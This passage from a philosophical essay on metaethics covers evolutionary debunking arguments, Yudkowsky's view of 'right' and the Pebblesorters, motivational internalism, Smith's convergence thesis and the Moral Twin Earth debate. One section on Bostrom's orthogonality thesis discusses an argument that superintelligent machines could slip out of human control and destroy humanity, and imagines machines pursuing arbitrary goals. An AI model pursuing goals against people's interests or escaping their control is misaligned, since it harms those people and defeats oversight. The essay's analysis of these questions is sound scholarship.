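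His assumption is also only about what is good *for the person who feels it*. It supports my belief that I have reason to take an aspirin when my head hurts, but not yet the belief that I should jump into a river to save a stranger's child. For that he would also have to claim that anyone's pain gives everyone a reason, and evolution doesn't seem to have favored that belief, at least where strangers are concerned.

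### Whether these replies assume what they must show

Enoch, Wielenberg and Skarsaune each start from a claim about value. Enoch assumes that survival is good, Wielenberg that creatures who can reason have rights, and Skarsaune that pleasure is good. Evolution probably influenced our confidence in these claims as much as in anything else, and it would have made us think survival good whether or not it was. So their replies to Street seem to rely on the kind of belief she questions.

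Realists can point out that we also rely on perception when we explain why perception is reliable. Biologists say our eyesight is fairly reliable because animals that failed to see dangers such as cliffs were less likely to survive. They know about cliffs by using their eyes, and we accept their explanation anyway. If we had to justify a whole class of beliefs without relying on any of them, we would have to give up perception and memory along with morality.

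However, cliffs help explain why animals came to see them, because cliffs killed the animals that didn't, whereas the goodness of survival plays no part in Enoch's explanation of why we think survival is good, and he has to add it afterwards.

A Pebblesorter philosopher could use the same form of argument as Enoch. It might say that building prime heaps is good, that its ancestors evolved to love prime heaps, and that its species was therefore lucky enough to evolve mostly true beliefs about value. We would not be persuaded, and it would have no reason to be persuaded by Enoch's argument either. So an argument of this form can't show anyone that their own species' evolved beliefs about value are mostly true.

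Skarsaune partly escapes the charge, because he never asserts that pleasure is good. But this also makes his conclusion modest. Suppose a sailor learns that someone may have tampered with her compass. Telling her that she is on course if it is sound and lost if it isn't doesn't help her decide whether to trust it. Skarsaune could fairly answer that he was only trying to block Street's argument from realism to scepticism, not to show how much moral knowledge we have.

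Street's argument also relies on an assumption. She says that our values would be very unlikely to match independent truths, given the huge number of logically possible truths about value. This treats the truth about value as if someone had picked it by tossing coins, like the programs in the table. A realist doesn't have to agree that "agony is good" was ever as likely to be true as "agony is bad". He has to rely on his moral beliefs to defend this. But to show that the match is improbable, Street has to set all of those beliefs aside, which leaves no way to judge which moral claims are likely, as Yudkowsky discovered when he tried to start from nothing.

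The third-factor replies therefore succeed as a defence. A realist who is already confident that pain is bad can accept everything Street says about evolution and explain, without appealing to luck, why his beliefs about pain turned out to be true. But the replies don't give someone who has lost that confidence a reason to regain it.

### What Yudkowsky calls the Gift

Yudkowsky agrees with Street about where our values came from. In *The Meaning of Right* he says there is no longer any reasonable doubt that the causes of morality lie within humanity. He calls it a "moral miracle" that so much ruthless competition between genes produced minds that love one another and appreciate beauty, and he calls the result "the Gift of morality". He thinks we shouldn't throw it away just because natural selection gave it to us by accident, since love could only have come from something that wasn't love.

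This resembles the third-factor replies, since Yudkowsky uses values that evolution gave him to judge that evolution gave him good ones. He acknowledges the circularity, saying that if our brains are untrustworthy, we reach that conclusion only by using those same brains. Street could reply that her doubt rests on the observation that natural selection favors whatever leaves more descendants, and that one can make this observation without having any moral views.

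But Street's dilemma is a problem only for someone who thinks our values have to match a standard fixed independently of them. Yudkowsky rejects that view. On his account, "right" stands for a function that evolution built into human brains, so it is no coincidence that human brains are roughly suited to computing it. Street recommends a similar solution, saying that opponents of realism can explain how our evolved attitudes relate to the truth about value. The coincidence disappears because human minds help determine what that truth is about, a role that Chappell thought no mind's preferences should have.

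## Whether a moral argument could persuade every possible mind

On Yudkowsky's account, an alien could know a great deal about what is right and still not want to save a drowning child. Many people find this hard to accept because they expect a sound moral argument to persuade any mind clever enough to follow it. If no argument could make the alien care about the child, they suspect that "it is right to save her" is only a human opinion.

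Yudkowsky thinks the expectation is mistaken and the suspicion doesn't follow. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008), he argues that for every argument, however convincing we find it, there is a possible mind that would not accept it. He applies this to arguments that the sky is blue as well as arguments that murder is wrong.

### The little grey man

Yudkowsky begins by noting that if we consider only minds that we could specify in a trillion bits or less, there are about 2 to the power of a trillion of them, so a claim about all of them has that many chances to be false. But having many chances to be false doesn't mean that a claim has an exception. For example, every whole number with fewer than a trillion digits is either odd or even. We also need a reason to think that minds can differ in how they respond to an argument.

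He imagines a mind that assents to a persuasive argument when one of its transistors puts out +3 volts. Someone could build a nearly identical mind with a trapdoor under that transistor. Just then, a little grey man climbs out and sets the output to −3 volts, so this mind doesn't assent. No law of physics rules this out. For the argument to convince every possible mind, something would have to stop the little man, even though nobody had built anything into the mind to do so.

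Yudkowsky thinks that people who expect some moral argument to persuade every possible mind are imagining a ghost in the machine, a reasonable core that could read the mind's program, see that it was mistaken and overrule it. The mind has no such core, because all its thinking consists of running the program. If we removed every assumption and habit of inference, we would be left with something like a rock rather than a perfectly open-minded student.

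This is convincing about physically possible minds, but it doesn't show that the altered mind is as rational as the original. The little grey man looks like a fault, and a broken calculator's wrong answers don't count against arithmetic. So a philosopher who believes that moral truth would move every *rational* mind can accept the example. She would then have to explain what is irrational about a Pebblesorter, which has no such fault.

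### Achilles and the Tortoise

Lewis Carroll, who taught mathematics at Oxford, had shown in 1895 that even logic can't compel a listener who won't draw conclusions. In his dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, the two characters discuss a step from Euclid:

- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: The two sides are equal to each other.

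The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z. Achilles asks him to accept a further statement, C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C and still doesn't accept Z. Achilles then asks him to accept D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and the Tortoise again accepts it without accepting Z. By the end Achilles has a thousand and one steps in his notebook, and the Tortoise expects several million more.

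Yudkowsky retells the story in *Created Already In Motion* (2008). He says the Tortoise lacks a "dynamic", which is something a mind does rather than a belief it stores. A mind that reasons adds Y to its beliefs when it believes X and "if X, then Y". Writing this rule down and adding it to a mind that doesn't already follow such rules only gives that mind one more sentence to store.

People don't reliably follow the rule either. One of Yudkowsky's readers pointed out that a person can know the word "aqueduct" and know that *aqua* is Latin for water without ever connecting the two.

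The essay then applies the idea to action, using an invented word. Suppose a mind believes that pulling a toddler off the train tracks is "fuzzle", and that there is a toddler on the tracks. It will do nothing unless it also has a dynamic that turns plans labelled "fuzzle" into movement. Believing that it would be fuzzle to act on such labels doesn't help. Proving to it that minds with this dynamic are more fuzzle than minds without it wouldn't help either, unless it already tended to rebuild itself in whatever way it believed was more fuzzle.

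One reader objected that this makes "fuzzle" mean only "what I have chosen to do", since a mind sends every plan it chooses to its muscles, including a plan to have lunch. This is a fair objection to the example if "fuzzle" is supposed to stand for "right", because a person can judge that something is right and choose something else. But it doesn't affect the main claim. Whatever connects moral belief with action in human beings, an argument can't create that connection in a mind that has nothing of the kind for the argument to work on.

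### Minds that reject induction

It is tempting to use these results against moral realism, as follows:

1. For any moral argument, there is a possible mind that it would not move.
2. A claim is objective only if some argument for it would move every possible mind.
3. So no moral claim is objective.

Yudkowsky accepts the first step but rejects the second, and concludes that objectivity can't depend on universal persuasion. The second step would imply that logic isn't objective, since it doesn't persuade the Tortoise. Yet hardly anyone thinks Z might be false while A and B are true. We think the Tortoise has failed to draw a conclusion that follows.

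The same goes for induction, the practice of expecting the future to resemble the past. In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, Yudkowsky imagines drawing nine balls from an urn, three red and six white, and asks how likely the next is to be red.

Suppose one person thinks that the maker of the urn chose the chance of red at random, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Another thinks that the urn began with ten red balls and ten white ones, and that nobody puts the drawn balls back. Before the first draw, both put the chance of red at 1/2. After the nine draws, the first puts it at (3 + 1)/(9 + 2) = 4/11. The second puts it at 7/11, because seven of the eleven remaining balls are red. Both have followed the rules of probability, but the same evidence has lowered the first person's estimate and raised the second's.

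There could be minds that treated everything like the second urn. The more often something had happened, the less they would expect it to happen again, so every sunrise would make them more doubtful about the next. If we asked why they kept using a method that had always failed, they would answer that it had never worked before, which by their standards is an excellent reason to expect it to work now.

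We can't refute these minds without using induction, which they won't accept. Yudkowsky's answer is to examine our own methods anyway, using the best methods we have. Induction has worked in the past, the universe appears orderly, and natural selection would have eliminated creatures that learned backwards. He recognises that this reasoning is circular, but in *My Kind of Reflection* he says that it is acceptable to use induction to judge how well induction will work.

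*Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* contrasts this with two sentences on a sheet of paper. According to the first, everything written on the sheet is true, and according to the second, a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. Nothing connects the paper with helium, so it would be an extraordinary coincidence if the second sentence were true, whereas we can describe how brains came to match their surroundings. That is a real difference, but we notice it only because we already reason inductively. The fact that every enquirer has to start somewhere doesn't show that we started in the right place.

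A mind that is unmoved by a moral argument is no more evidence against moral facts than the backward learner is evidence against induction. But this comparison only removes an objection. Someone could defend astrology the same way, so realists still need an independent reason to think there are moral facts.

### Whether the moral case is different

Chappell, the non-naturalist who debated Yudkowsky's theory on LessWrong, asked why anyone would treat the two cases differently. A mind might update its beliefs by the rules of probability, choose effective means to its ends, and still learn backwards, expecting past patterns to reverse. Chappell thinks such a mind is plainly unreasonable, and that this is a basic fact we can't explain in other terms. He sees no reason to accept such a fact about belief but rule out similar facts about what to want.

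Chappell has since developed the point with an example based on Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue". Roughly, a thing is grue if it is green and someone observes it before 2030, or if it is blue and nobody observes it until later. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Suppose that the emeralds people dig up after 2030 turn out to be blue. People who had expected them to be grue would have been right. Chappell thinks it was still unreasonable of them to expect this in 2025, and he asks why, given that their prediction came true.

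An opponent replied that standards of reasoning are self-justifying in a way that moral standards aren't, because anyone who argues about what is true, even against those standards, has to use them. This reply resembles Korsgaard's claim about what every agent must value and has a similar limit. Arguing requires some standards, such as consistency, but people who expect grue emeralds can be consistent. It is hard to see how arguing alone commits them to expecting green ones.

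A more obvious difference is that the backward learner is trying to predict what will happen and keeps failing, though its failures don't persuade it to change. A Pebblesorter that lets the child drown, by contrast, may succeed at everything it attempts.

The American philosopher Chris Heathwood argues that the two cases do differ, although he is a moral realist and says he doesn't welcome the result. He thinks facts about what we should believe are identical with non-normative facts, but that moral facts are not. Roughly, a belief's being justified is the same thing as its being probable given one's evidence. If so, the backward learner is wrong about probabilities, and there is no further fact about what it ought to think. Heathwood is responding to critics including Terence Cuneo, who compared moral norms with norms of belief in his reply to Mackie.

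Nine draws from the urn give no probability until we assume something about how the urn was filled, so Heathwood has to assume that there is a correct starting point. A critic can ask whether "correct" here means anything other than "reasonable". But even if Heathwood is right, that doesn't help the argument from unmoved minds, because a mind's failure to respond to some kind of fact doesn't show that there are no facts of that kind.

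### Judging that an act is right and being moved to do it

Unmoved minds do cause difficulties for some realists. Consider three claims:

1. There are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's attitudes, and a sufficiently clever Pebblesorter could know them.
2. Anyone who knows that an act is right is moved, at least a little, to do it.
3. A Pebblesorter could be as clever as you like and not be moved at all to save the child.

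These claims can't all be true if saving the child is one of the things a clever Pebblesorter could know to be right. The second claim expresses motivational internalism, the view that moral judgement necessarily brings some motivation. Motivational externalists deny this. They think that people usually do what they judge to be right because something else also motivates them, such as sympathy or a wish to be good.

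An externalist can accept both the first and third claims. Boyd and Railton do, since they allow that someone could understand morality and be indifferent to it. For them, the Pebblesorter is like a person who knows which foods are healthy but doesn't care about health. Its indifference is a fact about its motivation and is not evidence about whether moral facts exist.

Realists who are internalists have to give something up, and they could deny that the Pebblesorter really judges that saving the child is right. The British philosopher R. M. Hare pointed out that we sometimes put moral words in inverted commas, as when a cynic calls something "the right thing to do" and means only that other people would approve. Perhaps the Pebblesorter can use "right" only in this way. But then it lacks some moral knowledge, however clever it is, and the realist has to explain why only those who already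 care can have that knowledge.

In the case of the toddler on the tracks, an externalist would say that a mind could believe saving her was right but lack the dynamic that leads to action. An internalist would say that without that dynamic, the mind's belief isn't about rightness. The example can't show which of them is right, because they agree about what the mind stores and what it does.

Michael Smith defended a weaker kind of internalism in *The Moral Problem* (1994). On his version, someone who judges an act right is either moved to do it or irrational in some way. This allows for a depressed person who knows what she ought to do but can't bring herself to care.

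Smith supports internalism with the example of a voter. You intend to vote for a libertarian party because you think it is right. A friend then convinces you that your basic values were mistaken and that you should vote for the social democrats. If you are a good and strong-willed person, you will now want to vote for them. To explain this reliable change, an externalist seems to need to say that you have a standing desire to do whatever is right, and that your new motive derives from it. Smith thinks that this misdescribes good people, who care directly about honesty, fairness and the welfare of those around them. In his view, someone who cared about these things only because they were right would be making a fetish of morality.

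The externalist can reasonably answer that a person can want to do what is right and also care directly about her friends, just as someone can want to be healthy and also enjoy running. Her desire to do what is right may matter mainly when she changes her mind, and she may come to care directly about the new cause afterwards. If she has just discovered that her values were wrong, it doesn't seem fetishistic for her to be moved for a while by the thought that she ought to do better.

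### Smith's claim that rational agents would converge

Under Smith's weaker internalism, the question becomes whether the Pebblesorter is rational rather than what it knows. On his account of reasons, it isn't. He says we have a reason to do something if our fully rational selves would want us to do it. A fully rational agent has no relevant false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly. Deliberating correctly includes looking for a more unified and coherent set of desires, much as a scientist looks for general principles behind separate observations.

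So far this resembles the ideal-adviser theories of Railton and Lewis. Smith adds that all fully rational agents would converge on wanting the same things done in the same circumstances, whatever they had wanted to begin with. If he is right, a fully rational Pebblesorter would want to save the child.

Smith gives three main reasons for accepting this. First, when two people argue about whether there is a reason to do something, they take themselves to disagree about a single question, not to report what each of them would want. Second, if my reasons depended on the desires I happened to start with, they would depend on something arbitrary, and Smith thinks an arbitrary fact can't give anyone a reason. Third, moral argument often produces agreement, and where it fails we can often point to prejudice or an unwillingness to reflect. He doesn't claim to have proved convergence, and he accepts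 that without it there would be no moral facts.

David Sobel replied in *Do the Desires of Rational Agents Converge?* (1999) that Smith had not given good grounds for expecting this convergence. Smith's first reason is about what we presuppose when we argue, and we may presuppose something false, as Mackie thought we do. Similarly, the point about arbitrariness might show that reasons *would have to* be the same for everyone, without showing that there are any. Only the record of moral argument is evidence that desires would converge, and all of it comes from human beings, who had a great deal in common before they began to argue.

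Another example from the 2011 LessWrong discussion helps to test what coherence could achieve. A participant described a machine that wants to write the first thousand Fibonacci numbers on the Moon in digits a mile high, leaving out the 137th. If we told it that the omission was arbitrary, it would ignore us, because listening wouldn't help it write the numbers. Chappell answered that "irrational" is a distinctive criticism, close to "crazy" or "foolish", which can apply to an agent that pursues its aims efficiently.

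Smith could add that a search for coherence would lead the machine to put back the missing number, since it has no principle that would explain the gap. That is plausible, but the machine would then want all thousand numbers. Removing an exception makes its desires more coherent without moving them any closer to concern for drowning children. The Pebblesorters are a harder case for Smith, because their desires already have a single unifying principle and are much more coherent than ours.

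He could instead require more of correct deliberation, so that a mind that gave no weight to suffering would not count as fully rational. Convergence would then be much easier to secure. But the Pebblesorter could agree that it was irrational in this sense and still have no motive to change. We would also need a reason to think that this sense of "rational" did more than describe minds like ours.

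### Whether great intelligence would bring good goals

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the two axes of a graph, where a position on one axis doesn't determine the position on the other.

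By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve goals. He allows for some exceptions. A very simple mind may be unable to hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom does not think the thesis depends on David Hume's view that beliefs alone never move us to act. Even if some beliefs could, someone might build an agent with desires strong enough to override those beliefs. It also does not matter whether Parfit was right that a man who ignores the pain he will feel on future Tuesdays is irrational. Such a man could still be brilliant at achieving his goals, and Bostrom's claim is only about that kind of intelligence.

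Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, defended the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013). He points out that some theoretical designs for an ideal agent treat the goal as a separate component, so one could replace it without changing the machinery for learning and planning. He also argues that if the thesis were false, there would be some goals that no highly capable agent could be built to pursue, however much time and resources people had. It would even be hard to see how a machine that only answered questions could exist. If it could tell us how to build the largest possible number of prime heaps, we could connect it to a second machine that carried out its instructions, and the pair would pursue heaps very cleverly.

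This is a difficulty for anyone who thinks that intelligence itself rules out bad goals. They would have to make one of two claims that are hard to believe about an engineering question: that the first machine couldn't work out the answer, or that working it out would make the machine refuse to give it.

Steve Petersen's criticism, in *Superintelligence as Superethical* (2017), is about how a machine would get its goals. Programmers probably can't write down a complicated final goal in full, so the machine would have to learn it. Petersen argues that this requires reasoning about goals, by looking for the most coherent interpretation of them. He adds that there is no sharp boundary between one agent's goals and another's. You already consider the wants of your future self, who differs from you in some ways, as other people do. A superintelligent machine would see this especially clearly,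 so its search for coherence might extend to everyone's goals and become a kind of ethical reasoning.

Petersen claims only that this could happen. The step from one agent to many is doubtful, because a machine may know exactly what other people want without adopting it as a goal. A good poker player, for example, works out what her opponents want and uses it against them. Petersen's argument also has little bearing on simple goals, such as prime heaps, which a programmer can write down in a few lines.

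Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon ask instead what kind of intelligence the thesis is about. In *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2021), they criticise a common argument that superintelligent machines could destroy humanity. One premise is that machines may become so intelligent that we lose control of them. Müller and Cannon think this requires general intelligence of the human sort, which includes the ability to reflect on one's goals. The other premise is the orthogonality thesis, which they find plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to given ends. If the premises are about different kinds of intelligence, the conclusion doesn't follow.

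They are right that an agent that could never question its goals would lack something people have. But an agent can question its goals and keep them. A Pebblesorter philosopher might spend years asking whether heaps really mattered. It would have to judge the question by some standard, and if all its standards came from its love of heaps, it would probably conclude that they did and go back to sorting. Reflection would change its goals only if it already had some other concern, or if moral truth could motivate it without one.

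A moral realist can therefore accept the orthogonality thesis. To argue against it from realism, they would have to show that any very intelligent agent would discover the moral facts, that discovering them would motivate it, and that this motive would override its other aims. Externalists reject the second claim. Smith accepts it only for fully rational agents, and full rationality requires more than the planning ability Bostrom has in mind. Chappell doesn't need the second claim, since he can say that a superintelligent builder of prime heaps is extremely good at getting what it wants but unreasonable to want it.

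## Whether humans and aliens with other values disagree about what is right

If it is unreasonable to want prime heaps above all else, as Chappell thinks, we should be able to disagree with the Pebblesorters about what is worth wanting. Yudkowsky doubts that we would disagree. On his view, "right" and "p-right" stand for different standards, so a human and a Pebblesorter could each accept everything the other says about those standards. They would still be in conflict, because they can't both get what they want.

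One of Yudkowsky's readers imagined the two civilisations fighting for control of the galaxy. He asked why a mediator couldn't end the war by explaining that the two sides followed different standards, one called "ought" and the other "p-ought". Most people would say that such enemies disagree about what is right, and it seemed odd to claim that they agreed about everything.

Yudkowsky asked in reply whether a human disagrees with natural selection, and about what. He added that game theorists study agents with different goals without assuming that one agent could talk another into sharing its goals. They call such conflicts games or problems, not disagreements.

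He is right that there can be conflict without disagreement. But unlike natural selection, the Pebblesorters have opinions. They argue about heaps, change their minds and fight wars over the answers, so we still need to know whether any of their opinions contradict ours.

### Chappell's first objection

Chappell's first objection to Yudkowsky's theory, in the 2011 discussion on LessWrong, was that it rules out a kind of disagreement that plainly exists. Suppose Bob opposes abortion, Jane defends it, and no further information would change either mind. If "wrong" stands for whatever standard the speaker's mind embodies, Bob and Jane may be talking about different standards, and both may be speaking truly. Chappell thought they contradict each other. In his view, both have the concept of a reason, meaning a consideration that counts in favour of doing something, and they disagree about which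 features of an act provide one.

Yudkowsky's defenders replied that humans have much the same evolved machinery for moral thinking, and that nobody has worked out everything it implies. Two people may share a standard and disagree about what it implies, just as they can disagree about the answer to a long multiplication. Chappell accepted that this leaves more room for error and argument. But Yudkowsky's theory implies that two agents who knew every truth of logic and had different standards would have nothing left to disagree about, and Chappell thought they might still disagree.

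Another participant asked how a disagreement that nothing could resolve differs from talking past each other. A common test is to stop using the disputed word. Two people arguing about whether a tomato is a fruit can say instead that it contains seeds and that people don't put it in fruit salad, which leaves them nothing to disagree about. Bob and Jane could likewise agree that abortion violates Bob's standard and not Jane's. Yudkowsky would say that only a conflict between their aims remains, while Chappell would say that they still disagree about which standard gives them reasons.

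### Two planets with one moral vocabulary

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons had used a similar idea against naturalists such as Boyd. Chappell's blog post *Moral Twin Earth* (2011) illustrates their argument by supposing that the property of maximising happiness regulates our practices of praise and blame. On a causal theory of reference, "right" then refers to that property. Moral Twin Earth is a planet much like ours, except that conformity to Kant's categorical imperative regulates praise and blame there. Its inhabitants use the word "right" to judge people, actions and institutions, just as we do.

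Suppose a surgeon could save five patients by killing a sixth. An Earthling says this would be right and a Twin Earthling says it would not. The argument then runs:

1. If the causal theory is correct, "right" refers on each planet to the property that regulates its use there.
2. Different properties regulate its use on the two planets.
3. So if the causal theory is correct, the Earthling and the Twin Earthling are not contradicting each other.
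4. But they do seem to be contradicting each other.
5. So the causal theory is probably not correct.

The fourth step depends on a contrast with Putnam's original Twin Earth. When we say that water is H2O and our twins say that "water" is XYZ, few people think either side has made a mistake. As *Moral Twin Earth* points out, the surgeon's case seems different, which suggests that moral words don't work like the names of liquids.

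Chappell has since added the related complaint that the causal theory is parochial, because it lets a moral question be settled by which of the two planets we turn out to live on. If we found out that our oceans had always been full of XYZ, we would conclude that water is XYZ. Likewise, on the causal theory, if we found out that Kant's principle had always regulated our own use of "right", we should conclude that the surgeon must not kill the sixth patient.

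According to *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth*, the argument threatens Boyd's theory and any other naturalist theory that gives moral words sufficiently definite referents. Pekka Väyrynen notes in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* that Horgan and Timmons later applied it to moral functionalism. Jackson and Pettit's functionalism is the closest relative of Yudkowsky's theory.

Yudkowsky's theory faces the same objection as Boyd's, because on Chappell's reading, "right" would refer to something different for brains that embodied a different function. Yudkowsky has one defence that Boyd lacks, because his function F includes the arguments that would change our minds. If enough argument would lead the inhabitants of the two planets to agree, they have been using the same function and really do disagree about the surgeon. But Horgan and Timmons could stipulate that no argument would remove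 the difference. Yudkowsky would then have to say that the Earthling and the Twin Earthling are both correct.

### Why the Pebblesorters are a weaker case

It is much easier to believe this about the Pebblesorters than about the people of Moral Twin Earth, who feel guilty about doing what they call "wrong" and teach their children not to do it. We can suppose that they apply the word to theft, cruelty and nearly everything else we condemn. A translator would hardly hesitate to write "wrong". But a translator who watched the Pebblesorters scatter a heap of 91 pebbles would probably write "not prime", or perhaps "incorrect heap".

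R. M. Hare described a case between the two in 1952. A missionary lands on an island of cannibals and finds that they apply their word for "good" to people who are bold and collect many scalps, whereas he applies "good" to people who are meek and collect none. Hare thought the missionary and the cannibals disagree, since both use the word to commend people. They commend few of the same people, but they are still recognisably disputing what sort of person to admire.

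The Pebblesorters' word shares part of the role of "right", because it settles what they do. Perhaps they also have a more general word for whatever there is most reason to do, and believe that sorting pebbles always fits it. If so, we could use that word to contradict them. But Chappell claims only that an agent with radically different values *could* have such a concept, not that every intelligent agent does. If the Pebblesorters think only about heaps and never about reasons, he could say they are missing something and still agree with Yudkowsky that their statements don't contradict ours. His objection is therefore strongest for beings quite like us.

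### Replies to the argument

David Copp (2000), in *Milk, honey, and the good life on moral Twin Earth*, argues that the Moral Twin Earth argument does not threaten naturalism, although he thinks naturalists have trouble explaining why moral claims have authority. He is one of several philosophers who think that naturalism, or something close to it, is compatible with our intuitions about the case.

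One way to reconcile them is to say that translators match words by how people use them. We translate the French *maire* as "mayor" even though French and American mayors have different powers. Similarly, we could translate the Twin Earthlings' word as "right" even if it refers to a different property. This would explain why the translation seems natural, but not why the Earthling and the Twin Earthling seem to contradict each other about the surgeon. Horgan and Timmons replied in *Copping out on moral twin earth* (2000) that Copp's efforts only made the difficulty clearer.

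David Merli objected in 2002 that Horgan and Timmons had left out too much detail, and that their example is less convincing once it is filled in. For example, the two planets might make contact. If their inhabitants find one another's arguments relevant and are sometimes persuaded, it becomes doubtful that different properties regulate their words. If each side keeps finding the other's arguments irrelevant, it becomes less obvious that they are discussing the same question. Neil Levy, in *Moore on Twin Earth*, also thinks the case is underdescribed.

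Merli also argued that if we take the stipulations seriously, we have reason to revise our first impression. Some realists are willing to do this. *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* (2014) discusses critics who advise naturalists to accept that the speakers don't disagree, even though they seem to.

Janice Dowell (2014), in *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth*, raises a more basic objection. Putnam asked his readers to apply their own word, "water", to a liquid he described. Horgan and Timmons ask their readers whether a word in a language those readers don't speak means the same as one of their own. Dowell argues that fluency in English doesn't equip anyone to answer this.

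Dowell's evidence comes from research on how children learn to talk. They learn about 60,000 words by the end of high school, many of them from a single encounter. A blind child may recognise water by its taste and feel, and a sighted child by the look of the sea, yet they can use the word to talk to each other. Children also learn moral words early. If using "right" competently required knowing which similarities between languages make two words mean the same, she says, a small child would need the skills of a field linguist. She concludes that we can learn no more about the meaning of "right" from our impression of disagreement than we can learn about biology from a layman's hunch about whether two biological processes are of the same type.

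This is a good reason not to treat the impression as decisive. But people make such judgements when they meet speakers of an unfamiliar language, and their translations often work. Dowell could answer that a linguist can test a translation against what people say next, whereas a thought experiment ends with the first impression.

Yudkowsky could use Dowell's argument to dismiss Moral Twin Earth, but he might then lose some of his own evidence. He relies on our judgement that it would be wrong to kill even if a pill made us want to. We use our own word in making that judgement, as Putnam's readers did in making theirs. But Dowell favours an account of meaning, based on Ruth Millikan's work, on which even judgements like theirs are not evidence about meaning. If that account is correct, our judgement about the pill doesn't support Yudkowsky's theory of what "right" means either.

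### Clashing attitudes

Even if "right" differs in meaning between the planets, their inhabitants might still disagree in some way, since the meanings of two people's words don't always settle whether they disagree. If you say "I'm tired" and I say "I'm not tired", we use "tired" with the same meaning but don't disagree. Elliott and Isserow argue in *Moral Kombat* that disputes between communities create no special problem for analytic naturalism, the kind of naturalism that takes moral claims to be true partly by meaning. They think Horgan and Timmons's argument wrongly assumes a connection between meaning and disagreement.

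The American philosopher Charles Stevenson distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. Two friends who plan to eat together may agree about what every restaurant in town is like, but one wants music and the other wants quiet. Stevenson thought that moral disputes usually involve both kinds of disagreement. Horgan and Timmons draw a similar lesson from their own example, which *Good on Twin Earth* describes as a defence of non-cognitivism.

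This explains why the mediator couldn't end the war for the galaxy. The two sides understood each other's words but wanted incompatible things. Yudkowsky can accept all of this. Chappell replied that he knew Yudkowsky could allow for conflicting attitudes, but that the theory lacked disagreement in moral *judgement*.

Disagreeing seems to be different from wanting incompatible things. Two people who run for the same taxi want incompatible things, but neither need think the other is mistaken. Allan Gibbard tries to capture the difference by treating moral judgements as something like plans, which people can make for any situation, including ones they will never be in. The two people running for the taxi may have the same plan, which is that anyone in a hurry should try to catch it. But a human can plan to save the child even if she were in the Pebblesorter's place, with all its cravings. The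 Pebblesorter plans to finish the heap in that situation, so their plans conflict.

Gibbard's account comes closer to what Chappell wants, because each side rejects the other's answer to a single question about what to do. But on his account, neither side has anything to be right about beyond its own plan. Merli's last suggestion combines this approach with naturalism. He proposes that "right" refers to a natural property, possibly a different one on each planet, while the "ought" a person uses in finally deciding what to do expresses an attitude. The Earthling and the Twin Earthling could then both speak truly about what is right and still be opposed when one concludes that the surgeon ought to operate and the other that he ought not to.

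### Arguing over which concept to use

David Plunkett and Tim Sundell (2013) propose that people with different concepts can disagree about which concept to use. In one of their examples, sports commentators argued about whether the racehorse Secretariat belonged on a list of the twentieth century's greatest athletes. They knew how fast he had run and that he was a horse. Some used "athlete" in a sense that covers horses and others did not, so both sides might have spoken truly in their own sense of the word. The argument still mattered, because it affected who would get the honour of being on the list.

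Plunkett and Sundell call this a metalinguistic negotiation. Suarez, in *A Second‐Order Moral Twin‐Earth*, describes each speaker in such a dispute as commending one concept over another. Each can do this without discussing words at all, simply by using "athlete" in the way they think everyone should.

The proposal fits Moral Twin Earth well, especially if people from the two planets began to live together. They would need to decide whom to blame and what to teach in schools, so what they agreed to call "right" would matter to both groups. The proposal fits the Pebblesorters less well, because children would be no safer if the Pebblesorters agreed to leave the word "right" to us and use "p-right" themselves.

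A negotiation also needs something to settle it. The commentators could discuss what the list was for. But when the word is "right" or "ought", someone who says that we ought to use her concept seems to rely on the concept she is recommending.

### Whether one concept is the one to use

Matti Eklund makes this the central problem of *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017). He imagines a community whose word "ought\*" plays exactly the role in their lives that "ought" plays in ours, but is true of different actions. Suppose a surgeon ought to operate, but ought\* not to. If we ask which word he ought to be guided by, the answer may well be "ought", but if they ask which word he ought\* to be guided by, the answer may be "ought\*". Both answers could be true, and neither would help an undecided surgeon decide what to do.

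Two communities with different normative concepts may have no neutral way to ask which concept is *really* the one to use, because that phrase looks normative too, and each community could have its own version of it. A realist who thinks such alternative concepts are possible must either accept that there is a further question nobody can state, or admit that our normative questions matter less than they seemed to.

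*Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* describes a traveller who has visited Moral Twin Earth and learned everything about which acts are right there and which are right here. She still has to decide which body of knowledge to consult. The paper adds that knowing only which acts are right on Moral Twin Earth would be practically as bad as having false beliefs about what to do.

Although Chappell doesn't believe that reasons are natural facts, he has to answer Eklund too. If there are irreducible truths about reasons, there could also be irreducible truths about "reasons\*", the considerations that guide another community. Chappell can say that only reasons really count in favour of anything, but the other community will say that only reasons\* really\* do.

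Eklund considers whether realists could reply that a normative word's role determines what it refers to. Any two words used in the same way to settle what to do would then refer to the same property, however differently people applied them. The inhabitants of the two planets would contradict each other after all, and at least one side would be wrong about the surgeon.

This works less well for the Pebblesorters. If settling what to do were enough to fix what a word refers to, their word would refer to the same property as ours, and nearly everything they had said with it would be false. We don't usually interpret people that way. If a tribe applied some word to every heap with a prime number of pebbles and to nothing else, we would need a very good reason to deny that the word meant something about primes. A realist could add requirements to the role, such as a link to blame or to other people's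 interests, but then the Pebblesorters would lack normative concepts.

Yudkowsky's position is simpler because he doesn't think there is a further question. He says that any attempt to justify an ethical theory relies on a prior idea of what counts as a justification. But he must then give up the view that we and the Twin Earthlings are trying to answer the same question, which made the example persuasive.

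### What people say about the Pentars

Horgan and Timmons appeal to what seems true of disputes like these, as does Chappell. Experiments can test whether it seems true to other people. *Folk Moral Relativism* (Sarkissian, Park and colleagues, 2011) reports six experiments, four of which involve aliens much like the Pebblesorters.

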